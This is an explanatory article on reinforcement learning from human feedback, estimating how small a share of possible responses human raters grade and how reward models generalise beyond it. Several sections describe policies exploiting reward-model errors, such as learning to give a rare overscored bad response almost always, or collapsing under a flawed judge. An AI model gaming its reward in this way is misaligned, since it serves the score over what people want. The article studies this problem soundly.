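# The size of the action space in reinforcement learning from human feedback, and why human grading cannot cover it

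## How do human judgments become a training signal?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method of training a language model on people's judgments of its output. People read two responses to the same prompt and mark the better one. A separate neural network, the reward model, learns from many such choices to give any response a numerical score. Developers then train the language model to produce responses that score highly. They use the method for qualities that people can recognise but cannot write down as a rule, such as tact or humour.

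Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and reward. The program takes an action, receives a number, and adjusts so that actions with higher numbers become more likely. Usually an engineer writes the rule that produces the number. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) recounts that in 2011 two research groups independently proposed inferring the objective from people's preferences instead. The usual reference point for the modern method is *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), which trained programs to play Atari games and control simulated robots by asking people which of two video clips, each a second or two long, was better.

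Researchers began applying the technique to language models in 2019. In 2022 OpenAI used it to build InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that follows instructions, and then used nearly the same procedure for ChatGPT. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats RLHF as one part of "post-training", the stage after a model's initial training on web text. Developers first teach the model to imitate good answers, then apply RLHF, and now often add reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check.

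### From a choice to a score

The process starts with little information, as a real comparison shows. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, gives an example from PRISM, a collection of people's judgments on the answers of many language models. The prompt was "Do you know who the South African president is?" One model answered "Jacob Zuma", who was the previous president. GPT-4 answered that, as of its last update, the president was Cyril Ramaphosa, and added that the user should check a recent source. The rater preferred GPT-4's response.

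PRISM compares responses from different models, but in RLHF a developer more often draws both responses from the model being trained. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It picks each token at random according to probabilities it has computed, so the same prompt yields different responses on different draws. Researchers call the model the policy, meaning a rule that assigns a probability to every possible response.

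The rater's choice is one comparison, or label. It records which response the rater preferred, but not why. The rater may have cared about the right name, liked the advice to check, or preferred a full sentence to two words.

Raters compare responses instead of scoring them because, in the experience of Christiano and colleagues, people give consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores. For InstructGPT, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, had raters rank four to nine responses to a prompt, so each ranking yields 6 to 36 pairs instead of one.

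The reward model is usually a language model with its last layer replaced, so that it puts out a single number where it used to predict the next token. To fit that number to the comparisons, developers use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that statisticians have had since 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r(A) is the score of response A. Suppose the reward model gives the Ramaphosa response 1.5 and the Zuma response −0.5. The difference is 2, and sigmoid(2) is about 0.88, so the model predicts that a rater will pick the Ramaphosa response 88% of the time. Elo ratings in chess use the same idea, estimating the chance that one player beats another from the gap in their points.

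Training then reduces the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the rater's choice. The loss is 0.13 in this example and would have been 2.13 if the rater had picked Zuma. Each training step pushes the chosen response's score up and the other's down, with a strength proportional to the probability the reward model gave to the response the rater rejected (0.12 here, 0.88 in the reverse case). The same network parameters produce every score, so adjusting them for this pair also changes the scores of responses that nobody has read.

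The formula determines only the differences between scores, so adding 10 to both responses' scores leaves the 88% unchanged. Ouyang and colleagues therefore had to choose a zero point by hand, and set it so that answers written by their own raters had an average score of zero.

The Bradley-Terry formula also assumes that raters almost never err when one response is far better than the other, but real raters sometimes click the wrong button however large the gap. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10% chance that any given answer was random. In its simple form, the formula also assumes that all raters share one scale of quality. Liu and colleagues point out that this fails in practice because raters differ in expertise, attention and values. The raters for InstructGPT, whom OpenAI had screened and trained, agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

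### Training the policy

The developer then uses the reward model to train the language model, which is called the policy in reinforcement learning. The policy samples a response to a prompt, the reward model scores the response, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely. The classic algorithm is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits how much each update can change the policy.

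A policy that pursued the score alone could drift into text that exploits the reward model's mistakes. The standard objective therefore charges a price for moving away from the starting model. For a prompt x and responses y sampled from the policy π, training maximises

average of r(x, y) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where π_ref is the starting model, usually the one that has already learned to imitate good answers. KL stands for Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities has moved from another:

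KL(π ‖ π_ref) = average over y sampled from π of log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) )

The divergence is zero when the two policies are identical, and it grows as the new policy puts more probability on responses that the starting model rarely gave. A larger β penalizes divergence more heavily, which keeps the new policy closer to the starting model.

To see the trade-off in a simple case, suppose only the two South African responses were possible, the starting model gave the Ramaphosa response 40% of the time, the scores were 1.5 and −0.5 as before, and β was 1.

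| Chance of the Ramaphosa response | Average score | KL divergence | Score minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% (no change) | 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 |
| 83% | 1.16 | 0.39 | 0.77 |
| 100% | 1.50 | 0.92 | 0.58 |

Always giving the better response earns the highest score, but beyond 83% the penalty grows faster than the score, so the best policy gives the better response 83% of the time. The exact solution multiplies the starting model's probability for each response by e^(r/β), then rescales the results so that they sum to one. Halving β to 0.5 raises the better response's probability from 83% to 97%. A response that the starting model hardly ever gave stays rare unless its score is high enough to compensate.

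In practice β can be very small. Ouyang and colleagues used 0.02. At that value, if two responses' rewards differ by two points, the exact solution would multiply the odds of the higher-scoring one over the other by e^100. A penalty this small therefore lets the policy move far from the starting model if training goes on long enough.

### Tokens and whole responses

Reinforcement learning theory describes any learner by the actions open to it, and papers on RLHF use the word "action" in two senses.

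*RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes text generation at the token level, where each token is an action. The state is the prompt plus everything the model has written so far, and the possible actions are the tokens in its vocabulary, about 32,000 for Meta's early LLaMA models. A 300-token response is therefore a sequence of 300 actions.

At the response level, the whole response is a single action. The model receives a prompt, answers, and gets one score, and the episode ends. Theorists call this a bandit problem, after the slot machine, where a player pulls a lever once and gets a payout. Lambert describes RLHF this way, as do Liu and colleagues. Papers sometimes mix this sense of "action" with the token-level one. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (2023) defines the action space as the possible next tokens and shortly afterwards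 calls the full sequence "the action".

Treating the whole response as one action and treating each token as an action both fit the same computation. The probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, and the KL penalty likewise splits into one term per token. Papers disagree about which description helps more with training. *Back to Basics* (2024) argues for the whole response. The reward model's score arrives only with the special token that ends the response, and every earlier token receives only its share of the KL penalty. Choosing a token simply adds it to the text, so the result of each action is certain. The paper therefore reduces the chain of decisions to a bandit problem. *DPO Meets PPO* (2024) argues for treating each token as an action. It keeps the Bradley-Terry model of preferences but replaces the single score with a reward for each token, because it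 holds that a rule from prompts to whole sentences leaves out how a language model writes.

Under either description, human raters grade whole responses. GPT-4's answer about South Africa began with the word "As", which no rater could have judged right or wrong without seeing what followed. The rater read two finished answers and chose between them, so the resulting label applies to each answer as a whole. The action space that graders would have to cover is therefore the set of all complete responses. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens is small enough to list, but each additional token in a response multiplies the number of possible responses by 32,000.

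### Why people do not score the responses themselves

To train InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues employed about 40 contractors, who ranked responses to some 33,000 prompts. Reinforcement learning then used about 31,000 prompts with no human labels. The policy sampled 256,000 responses, roughly eight per prompt, in batches of 512, with an update after every batch. Without a reward model, the contractors would have had to read and score 512 new responses 500 times, and training would have paused each time until they finished. They could not have scored the responses in advance, because the latest version of the policy generated each batch.

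Christiano and colleagues used a reward model in 2017 for the same reason. They judged direct human reward "prohibitively expensive" for systems that need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, and with the reward model, people could give feedback on less than 1% of what the program did. Kaufmann and colleagues add that training the reward model separately from the policy lets developers fit it with ordinary supervised learning, test it on its own before using it, and train the policy on unlabeled episodes.

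Some methods do without a separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which a group led by Rafael Rafailov introduced in 2023, rearranges the exact solution of the penalised objective to express the scores in terms of the best policy. The difference in score between two responses equals β times the difference in how much the policy has raised each one's log-probability above the starting model's. Liu and colleagues show how putting this difference into the Bradley-Terry formula lets a developer fit the policy to the comparisons in one step. DPO does not reduce the dependence on a limited set of comparisons, because the policy's probabilities now have to generalise to uncompared responses, as the reward model's scores did.

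### Offline, online and on-policy collection

Developers can gather all the comparisons before policy training begins, which is called offline collection. In online collection, people continue comparing responses while the policy trains, and developers keep refitting the reward model to the growing set of comparisons.

On-policy data are comparisons between responses sampled from the current model. Labels collected during training are not necessarily on-policy, because a team could still show its raters old responses. Comparisons between the starting model's responses are on-policy when training begins, but become less so with each update as the model shifts towards responses it used to give rarely.

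Christiano and colleagues collected human comparisons online, meaning during training. While the program played, people compared clips of its recent play and the reward model learned from their answers. New labels arrived more slowly as training went on. The team also tried gathering every comparison at the start. In the table-tennis game Pong, the program trained that way sometimes learned to avoid losing points but never to score any, and it kept up the same rally indefinitely. The reward model had learned only part of the goal from early play, and the program then moved into situations that the early clips had not shown.

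Most language-model developers have settled between the two by working in rounds. Ouyang and colleagues describe a loop in which raters compare responses from the current best policy, and the team then fits a new reward model and trains a new policy. Most of their comparisons, though, came from models that had not yet been through reinforcement learning. Meta documented five rounds of RLHF for Llama 2 in 2023, and Lambert reports that leading models now go through many rounds of post-training. Working in rounds means developers don't need raters available throughout training, but within each round the policy still moves away from the responses that people last compared.

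## How many answers can a model give, and how many can people grade?

A response of 200 tokens is about 150 English words. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are 32,000^200 possible strings of that length, or about 10^901. Including shorter responses adds almost nothing to the total, because each token removed divides the number of possible strings by 32,000.

Chaudhari and colleagues extend this single-prompt count to a hypothetical dataset that pairs every possible prompt with every possible response. If V is the vocabulary and T is the number of tokens in the prompt and response together, the dataset has |V|^T entries. For a 50-token prompt and a 200-token response, T is 250, which gives about 10^1126 pairs.

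They then define two coverage ratios, which compare what people have graded with this imaginary dataset:

κ = graded prompts / all possible prompts

ρ = graded responses / all possible responses to the graded prompts

Showing raters two responses to each of a million new prompts raises κ but not ρ, because each new prompt has its own full set of ungraded responses. To raise ρ, raters would have to compare more responses to the same prompt. Chaudhari and colleagues describe both ratios as extremely small in practice.

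### Leaving out the gibberish

Nearly all of the 10^901 strings are nonsense, such as 200 punctuation marks and word fragments in random order. People hardly need to grade those, since a trained language model assigns them almost no probability. A fairer count would include only the responses the model has a realistic chance of giving.

Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, offer a way to estimate that number. They start from entropy, a standard measure of how unpredictable a random choice is. The entropy H of a model's responses to a prompt is the average of −log π(y|x), where π(y|x) is the probability that the model gives response y to prompt x. Dividing H by the number of tokens N and taking the exponential gives the branching factor:

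B = exp(H / N)

A model's branching factor, B, is the number of equally likely options per token that would be as unpredictable as the model's actual choices. A roll of a fair die has a branching factor of 6. If a model gives one token a 90% chance and another 10%, the branching factor is 1.38, because the second option rarely comes up. The effective number of responses of N tokens is B^N, rather than 32,000^N.

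Nobody can add up the entropy over every possible response, so Yang and colleagues estimated it from 50 sampled responses to each prompt. At each step, they sampled only from the most likely tokens that together held 90% of the probability. For short responses, they computed the entropy of the next token at every position. For long ones, they used a figure that takes less computation, the negative log-probability of the sampled response divided by its length. They relied on a theorem that the two figures converge as responses get longer.

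The main tests used Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 models on exam questions, news writing, stories, text with banned words, and random strings. They compared base models, which have had only their initial training on text, with versions that had also gone through instruction training and RLHF. The later training made the branching factor 2 to 5 times smaller overall and up to ten times smaller at the first few tokens, for example reducing it from 12 to 1.2.

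Yang and colleagues suggest that the trained models have learned to open with stock words such as "Sure", which make the rest of the response easier to predict. To test this, they had a small instruction-trained model supply the next word whenever a large base model gave no word a high probability. Most of the supplied words came early in the response, and the base model's branching factor fell soon after.

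A model with a branching factor of only 1.2 can still give a great many responses. Suppose a model is certain of nine tokens in every ten, and at the tenth picks among six equally likely ones. Its branching factor is 6^(1/10), or about 1.2. Over 200 tokens it makes 20 picks, so it can give 6^20 different responses, about 4 × 10^15. Using the rounded factor instead gives 1.2^200, about 7 × 10^15.

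Most of the averages that Yang and colleagues measured are above 1.2, and small differences per token compound over a whole response. The last column below assumes each average holds for 200 tokens.

| Case | Options per token | 200-token responses |
|---|---|---|
| Any token in the vocabulary | 32,000 | 10^901 |
| Stories, base model | 4.05 | 10^121 |
| Stories, after learning to imitate good answers | 2.35 | 10^74 |
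| Stories, after PPO or DPO as well | 2.17 | 10^67 |
| Science exam questions, Llama 3 70B Instruct | 1.28 | 10^21 |
| Illustration | 1.2 | 7 × 10^15 |

The three story figures come from one public series of models, in which imitation training accounted for most of the fall. The exam figure comes from sampling at a lower temperature, which makes likely tokens even more likely and so reduces variety.

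None of these numbers is a hard limit. A model can still give responses outside the effective set, each with a small probability, and the 90% cut-off excluded the rarest tokens from the estimate. The set is also specific to one model, and it changes as reinforcement learning shifts the probabilities.

However, B^N overcounts meanings because it treats "Paris is the capital" and "The capital is Paris" as two responses. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) sampled 50 responses to each open-ended question from each of a range of models, and often got similar or repetitive text. But even if every meaning had a million wordings, 7 × 10^15 responses would still contain 7 billion different meanings. Wording also matters to raters, since the same advice can be tactful or rude, and Lambert lists length and formatting among the features that bias people's choices. A count that merged all paraphrases would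 therefore leave out some of what developers use RLHF to teach.

### What people have graded

The first collections of comparisons for language models came from OpenAI. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) had people compare continuations of a text and, separately, summaries. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) released comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts, with each summary under about 48 tokens long. Comparing even these short summaries was slow. Before reading the post, labellers wrote down what they took each summary to mean, which exposed ambiguities they might otherwise have missed.

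Later datasets were collected for chat assistants and had longer responses. Anthropic published two in 2022, one on helpfulness and one on harmlessness. Meta described a much larger private dataset in *Llama 2* (2023). Meta's raters wrote a prompt and then chose between two responses from different versions of the model. For *BeaverTails* (2023), a public safety dataset, people judged pairs of answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness.

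Public websites have since become another source. On these "arenas", a visitor puts a prompt to two anonymous models and votes for the better response. The best known, Arena, had collected about 240,000 votes by January 2024, according to *Chatbot Arena* (2024). In *$100M in eight months*, the company's chief executive, Angelopoulos, says the total had passed 82 million by June 2026. Arena calls this the world's largest human-preference dataset for AI evaluation, but only part of it concerns text, because the site also ranks image and video generators.

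Outside researchers can use far less of it. *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026) uses the latest public release, which covers votes from April to July 2025. The French government also runs an arena, described in *compar:IA* (2026), and publishes the votes under an open licence.

| Collection | Year | Human comparisons | Material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues | 2019 | 5,000 | Text in a given style |
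| Ziegler and colleagues | 2019 | 60,000 | Summaries |
| Stiennon and colleagues | 2020 | 64,832 | Summaries |
| Anthropic, both sets | 2022 | 166,353 | Assistant responses |
| *Llama 2* | 2023 | 1,418,091 | Assistant responses |
| *BeaverTails* | 2023 | 361,903 | Answers to risky questions |
| Arena, public release | 2025 | 135,634 | Responses from 53 models |
| *compar:IA* | 2026 | Over 250,000 | Mostly French conversations |

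The arena figures overstate what any one developer can use. Votes are spread over many models, and in early 2024 each model on Chatbot Arena averaged about 8,000 votes. Many records also lack a clear verdict. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) started from 641,277 turns of conversation on the French site and kept 137,293 decisive votes on French conversations.

The largest companies may also hold more data than the published figures show. Lambert calls the collection of preference data one of the most opaque parts of RLHF, and says that nobody outside the companies knows the balance of human and AI labels used to train the latest models.

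### What a comparison costs

Choosing between two responses is quick compared with writing a good one. For *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), OpenAI's labellers produced comparisons three times as fast as they wrote summaries. The time per judgment still varies widely with the material:

- The annotators for *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), fewer than 20 people, took between 10 seconds and 5 minutes per pair, at an estimated cost of 10 to 70 cents. They produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months.
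- For *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026), people needed just under a minute to give a verdict on an item. When they also went back and explained their reasoning aloud, the total came to about six minutes.
- In the experiment for *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), people took 419 seconds on average, about seven minutes, to choose between two long responses to a deliberately difficult request.

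Meta's 1.4 million comparisons would take about 24,000 hours at one minute each, or 165,000 hours at 419 seconds each. The raters for *Artificial Hivemind* earned about $15 an hour, which would put wages between $350,000 and $2.5 million. Buying labels from a specialist company costs more than wages alone. Lambert puts the price of a smaller contract, delivered over six weeks, at about $500,000, and warns that developers often have to discard much of the early material.

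A large company can afford such sums, but spending more adds little coverage. Ten times the money buys roughly ten times as many comparisons, while at a branching factor of 1.2, adding 13 tokens to a response multiplies the number of possible versions by more than ten. In *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) call the volume of human feedback "a major bottleneck" in practice.

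Developers also have to decide whether to use each label on a new prompt, another response to an old prompt, or a second opinion on a pair somebody has already judged. Meta's team chose two-way comparisons mainly because these let them cover the widest range of prompts. Stiennon and colleagues usually asked only one person about each pair so that they could get through more pairs, even though the majority view of three labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time and a single labeller's view only 72%.

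*Artificial Hivemind* made the opposite choice. To measure how much people's opinions differ, it collected 15 responses to each of 50 prompts and had 25 people rate each response, so its 18,750 ratings covered only 750 responses.

### A coverage ratio for Llama 2

The statistics in *Llama 2* are detailed enough for a rough estimate of ρ. The responses averaged 234 tokens, and each comparison covered two of them. Assume that every comparison had its own prompt and that the branching factor was 1.2. Each prompt then had 1.2^234 effective responses, about 3.4 × 10^18, of which people graded two:

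ρ ≈ 2 / (3.4 × 10^18) ≈ 6 × 10^−19

Adding more prompts does not change this result, because each prompt adds two graded responses and 3.4 × 10^18 possible ones. If Meta's raters had made all their comparisons on a single prompt and never seen the same response twice, they would have graded 2.8 million responses, which is less than a trillionth of the effective set. If the 82 million votes on Arena were used the same way, they would cover about one response in 20 billion.

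The estimate depends heavily on the branching factor, which nobody measured for Meta's comparisons. At 1.28, the figure for exam questions, ρ would be about 2 × 10^−25. For ρ to reach even 1%, the branching factor would have to be about 1.02, so the model would almost never have a real choice of words.

The ratio for prompts, κ, is harder to correct for gibberish because Yang and colleagues measured only responses. The latest message in Meta's dialogues averaged 31 tokens. There are about 5 × 10^139 strings of that length, so 1.4 million different prompts would give a κ of about 3 × 10^−134. Most of the missing prompts are nonsense that no user would type, so κ is a poor measure of how well the raters covered real requests.

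Such small ratios do not by themselves prevent learning, because a reward model can generalize from one response to similar ones.

### Long reasoning and agent tasks

Reasoning models write a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer, and the extra length enlarges the space of possible responses. Yang and colleagues tested two Llama models that had learned to reason from the output of DeepSeek's R1. On science exam questions, both had a branching factor of 1.23, slightly below the 1.28 of the ordinary Llama 3 70B Instruct. They were also more predictable than ordinary instruction-trained models over the same number of tokens.

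Length outweighs this difference. If the branching factor stayed at 1.23 throughout a chain of 10,000 tokens, there would be about 10^899 effective chains, nearly as many as there are possible 200-token strings, including gibberish. The branching factor usually falls as a response goes on, so the real number is probably lower, but even a factor of 1.05 would give about 10^212.

Many of these chains lead to the same final answer. A rater who sees only the answer does not have to tell the chains apart, so grading takes less time, but the label gives no direct information about which steps were sound.

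Agent tasks add another source of variety. An agent is a model that acts in many steps, for instance by running commands or searching the web, and reads the result of each step before choosing the next, so its actions depend on those results as well as on its own earlier tokens. Yang and colleagues tested a single step of this kind by giving models a task, a partly finished plan and a message from the environment. The branching factor was higher after a message that reported an event that upset the plan, or that contained random noise, than after a message that all was going as expected. The difference was smaller in models with more alignment training. An agent that keeps getting unexpected results may therefore not become steadily more predictable the way a model writing alone usually does.

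People also need longer to judge an agent's work. *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026) collected Arena users' votes on pairs of websites that AI agents had built. It kept only votes from people who had spent between one and ten minutes using the sites, a pace of six to 60 comparisons an hour. After this and other filters, 6,858 comparisons remained, about a twentieth the size of the 2025 public release of Arena votes. The researchers believe this is still the largest open collection of its kind. Users voted on the finished websites, so a single label has to cover every command and edit that went into building them.

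## What does a reward model learn about answers nobody graded?

The comparisons only partly determine the scores a reward model gives to ungraded responses. Chaudhari and colleagues call the fit underdetermined because many reward functions match the graded data perfectly but differ everywhere else. They add that almost all of these functions misrepresent what people want.

The one that training picks depends on what the network already represents from its earlier training on text and on which patterns it learns fastest. Researchers call these tendencies the network's inductive bias.

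### An example with length and correctness

Suppose a reward model scores responses on just two features, whether the response is correct and whether it is long:

r = a × correct + b × long

Each feature is 1 if present and 0 if absent. In every graded pair, one response is correct and long and the other is wrong and short, so their scores always differ by the sum of the two weights, a + b. If raters choose the correct, long response 88% of the time, the Bradley-Terry formula gives a score difference of about 2. Any two weights with that sum fit the ratings equally well.

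| a (correct) | b (long) | Difference in the graded pairs | Short correct answer minus long wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −1 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 0 | 2 | 2 | −2 |

All four rows fit the data equally well, but they differ on whether a short correct answer scores higher than a long wrong one. A million more pairs of the same kind would let us estimate a + b more precisely, but a − b would remain unknown.

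Training still has to end with particular weights. If a and b both start at zero, each step raises them equally, because the features always appear together. Training ends at a = b = 1, and the long wrong answer and the short correct answer get the same score. If the network's signal for length is three times as strong, so that a long response registers as 3 instead of 1, each step raises b three times as much as a, and length also counts three times as much in the score. Training then ends with correctness worth 0.2 points and length worth 1.8, so the long wrong answer scores 1.6 points higher. If the signal for correctness were the stronger one, the short correct answer would score higher by the same margin.

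A single comparison of a different kind can show which weight is larger. If a rater sees a short correct answer beside a long wrong one and picks the correct one, only weights with a greater than b predict that choice. Estimating the size of the difference takes repeated judgments. If raters picked the correct answer 82% of the time, a − b would be 1.5, giving a = 1.75 and b = 0.25. Repeated judgments also reduce the risk that one rater's mistake reverses the order.

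### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

A score comes with no explanation, so it is hard to see which features a real reward model relies on. Generative reward models make this a little easier, because they write out their reasons before giving a verdict. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often such a model gives unsound reasons for a correct verdict. In one example, a user says a presentation went terribly. The reward model correctly picks the kinder of two replies, but its stated reason is that the reply uses bullet points.

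Google's Gemini 3 Pro made it possible to measure this at scale by writing reference reasons for each verdict and then checking whether the reward model's reasons matched them. Two models, RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B, had almost the same accuracy on the HelpSteer3 benchmark (74.7% and 74.1%), but 59.0% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts failed the check on reasons, compared with 40.0% of Qwen3-14B's.

Lai and colleagues then trained Qwen3-14B further in two ways. When they rewarded it for correct verdicts alone, accuracy rose to 75.5%, but the share of correct verdicts with unsound reasons also rose, from 40.0% to 46.9%. When they rewarded it only if the reasons matched as well, accuracy was 76.3% and the share fell to 29.2%. Rewarding verdicts alone did not determine which reasons the model gave, much as the graded pairs in the example did not determine a − b.

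For a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, the share on HelpSteer3 stayed at about 45% instead of rising. Gemini 3 Pro both wrote the check's reference reasons and judged the matches, so its own low rate of 5.6% means little. A model's written reasons also may not be what produced its verdict.

### Unfamiliar prompts

Chaudhari and colleagues distinguish two gaps in the graded data. The prompt gap is the set of prompts that developers never sampled, and the response gap is the set of responses that the sampling model never gave, even to prompts that raters saw.

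Benchmarks for reward models mostly test the prompt gap. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) uses 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them unpublished questions from real users. For most items, a reward model has to score one correct response above three wrong ones. Leading models scored at least 20 points lower than on the original RewardBench, which reused prompts from existing tests.

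Unfamiliar prompts explain only part of that drop, because the new test also offered four responses instead of two. A model that ranks 90% of pairs correctly would rank the right response above three wrong ones only 73% of the time (0.9³), if its errors were independent.

The results also varied widely by type of task. The best model in the 2025 ranking, from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, picked the on-topic answer 98.4% of the time. Its accuracy was 77.6% in mathematics and 66.3% on precise instructions such as "Answer without the letter u".

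Zhou and Li (2026), in *RMGAP*, tested whether reward models can adjust to a change in what the user wants. For each of 1,097 items, language models wrote four responses in different styles, and then a prompt to suit each style. In one item, on the meaning of "armed robbery", a terse, formal answer suits a request for a legal definition, while a long, chatty one suits a safety workshop for teenagers. A reward model with a fixed bias towards long answers would therefore be right only when the prompt called for one.

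The best of 24 reward models chose the right response out of four 49.27% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B scored about 49% here, though it averaged 78.4% on RewardBench 2. Language models did most of the quality control and people inspected a 20% sample, so some of the models' apparent errors may be mistakes in the answer key.

Zhou and Li also tested policies trained with DPO, which doesn't use a separate reward model. A reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B ranked 62.7% of pairs correctly, while the scores implied by a DPO policy from the same series ranked 55.4% correctly.

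### Unfamiliar responses

Testing the response gap requires a policy that behaves differently from the one that supplied the comparisons. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) ran such a test with simulated robots and grid worlds in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*. They generated the preferences from a known true reward so they could check the results. One policy trained alongside the reward model and supplied the clips to be compared. They then froze the reward model, trained a new policy on it from scratch, and measured the new policy's true reward.

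In HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, every run used 2,000 comparisons. McKinney and colleagues varied how long the original policy trained between rounds of comparison, up to a total of 8 million steps. Longer training improved the original policy but made the new policy worse.

They suggest this happened because the longest-trained policies supplied clips of mostly good running. The reward model was therefore trained on few comparisons involving the poor movement that a new policy starts with.

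A grid world with two rooms showed the cause more directly. The true reward came from staying in the inner room, and the original policy seldom left it, so the comparisons barely constrained the scores in the outer room. The reward network sometimes scored squares in the outer room higher than any in the inner room, and some new policies earned almost no true reward. Averaging five reward networks prevented these failures. In a simpler one-room grid, training the original policy for longer did not hurt new policies.

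Wrong scores can still produce a good policy, because many reward functions encourage the same behaviour. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) describes a grid world in which adding a second goal distorted a reward model's scores, but a policy trained on them still performed well. In another environment, a reward model that relied on the same kind of misleading cue could produce a policy that earns no true reward.

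A language model is already trained before RLHF begins, so the closest comparison comes from Malik and colleagues. They used 17 reward models to train Tulu 3 8B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, with PPO. The model averaged 54.1 on nine tasks before this training and about 60 after training with reasonably good reward models from its own family. Reward models built on a different version of Llama often failed to improve it, even when they had top scores on RewardBench 2. Results also fell sharply when the reward model and the policy were trained on different sets of prompts.

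These failures fit the idea that a reward model works best on familiar material. But changing the base model also changes the network's inductive bias, so the experiment cannot show how much of the drop came from unfamiliar responses.

### Why a low error can still give a bad policy

Developers usually judge a reward model by its average error on data like its training data. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2024) proved that a low average error does not guarantee a good policy. A response that is rare in the data has little weight in the average, so the average error can be low even if the reward model scores that response much too high. A policy trained on those scores can then learn to give that response all the time.

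Suppose the sampling model gives a certain bad response once in 10,000 samples, and the reward model scores it 10 points too high but scores every other response correctly. The average error per sample is only 0.001 points. Yet if all other responses score 0, a policy that maximises the score will always give the bad response.

Fluri and colleagues also proved that a penalty for moving away from the starting model does not necessarily prevent this. With β = 1, the exact solution multiplies the bad response's probability by e^10, or about 22,000. After rescaling so that all probabilities sum to 1, the policy gives that response 69% of the time.

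Fluri and colleagues also proved that a low enough error does guarantee a good policy, but the required error can be tiny. If the rarest response has probability p in the data, an average error of ε allows an error as large as ε/p on that response. In the estimate for Llama 2, each prompt had about 3.4 × 10^18 effective responses. If they were all equally likely, keeping every score within one point of the truth would require an average error below 3 × 10^−19, which no test set is large enough to confirm.

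The theorem proves that, in the worst case, a reward model with low error can lead to a bad policy. It doesn't establish how often training produces such a reward model. Experimental results are mixed and depend heavily on how far the policy moves from its starting point.

Malik and colleagues found that a reward model's benchmark accuracy predicts its results well when the policy stays fixed. In best-of-N sampling, a language model writes several responses and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. With 16 responses per prompt, the average results of 113 reward models correlated at 0.87 with their scores on RewardBench 2. All the responses came from the unchanged starting model, so the reward models never scored the output of a policy that had been trained against them.

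Under PPO, accuracy predicted much less. Among reward models from the policy's own family, those with very low scores gave worse results, but those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good policies. The two models that Lai and colleagues compared scored within a point of each other on three benchmarks, but when each was used to train the same 8-billion-parameter policy, the policy kept improving with Qwen3-14B and collapsed with RRM-32B. RRM-32B gave unsound reasons more often, which may explain the collapse, though the two models differ in other ways too.

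A reward model's accuracy better predicts how well it will train a policy when it is tested on relevant prompts. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) used a trusted reward model in place of true human preferences and compared how much other reward models improved a policy. Accuracy on the policy's training prompts predicted the improvement far better than accuracy on RewardBench 2, which correlated negatively with it. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports that scores on its own test, built around individual users' preferences, track policy quality much better than scores on other benchmarks.

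Even so, the most accurate reward model may not be the most useful one. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) trained policies with versions of a judge saved at different points in its training, and the most accurate version did not produce the best policy. Training the judge still helped, since policies trained with a judge that gave only a verdict peaked at a rating of 961 on a more trusted measure, compared with 476 for policies trained with the same judge before that training.

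### What pretraining contributes

Reward models generalise as well as they do partly because they start as language models. Pretraining on text gives sentences with similar meanings similar internal representations, so a comparison that changes one response's score also changes the scores of its paraphrases. In the example with two weights, pretraining can also strengthen the network's signal for correctness relative to length, so that training puts more weight on correctness when either could explain the grader's preference.

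Malik and colleagues found that a reward model's performance in mathematics depended on its starting model. Reward models built on Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, which is strong in mathematics, outperformed reward models ten times their size built on Llama and Tulu. The choice of comparison data made no clear difference in mathematics. Reward models also inherited abilities that their base models had gained in post-training.

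*Rewarding DINO* (2026) tested a robotics reward model on reworded goals and on a new task. It trained the reward model on images of a robot at work and used a pretrained language model to encode the written goal. New wordings of familiar goals reduced the reward model's pairwise accuracy by only 0.002. When the robot had to close a drawer after training had shown only drawers being opened, accuracy fell from 0.93 to 0.51, about the same as guessing. Most of that drop came from random movements. On skilled attempts, the reward model's ranking still had a 0.72 correlation with the true one, down from 0.94.

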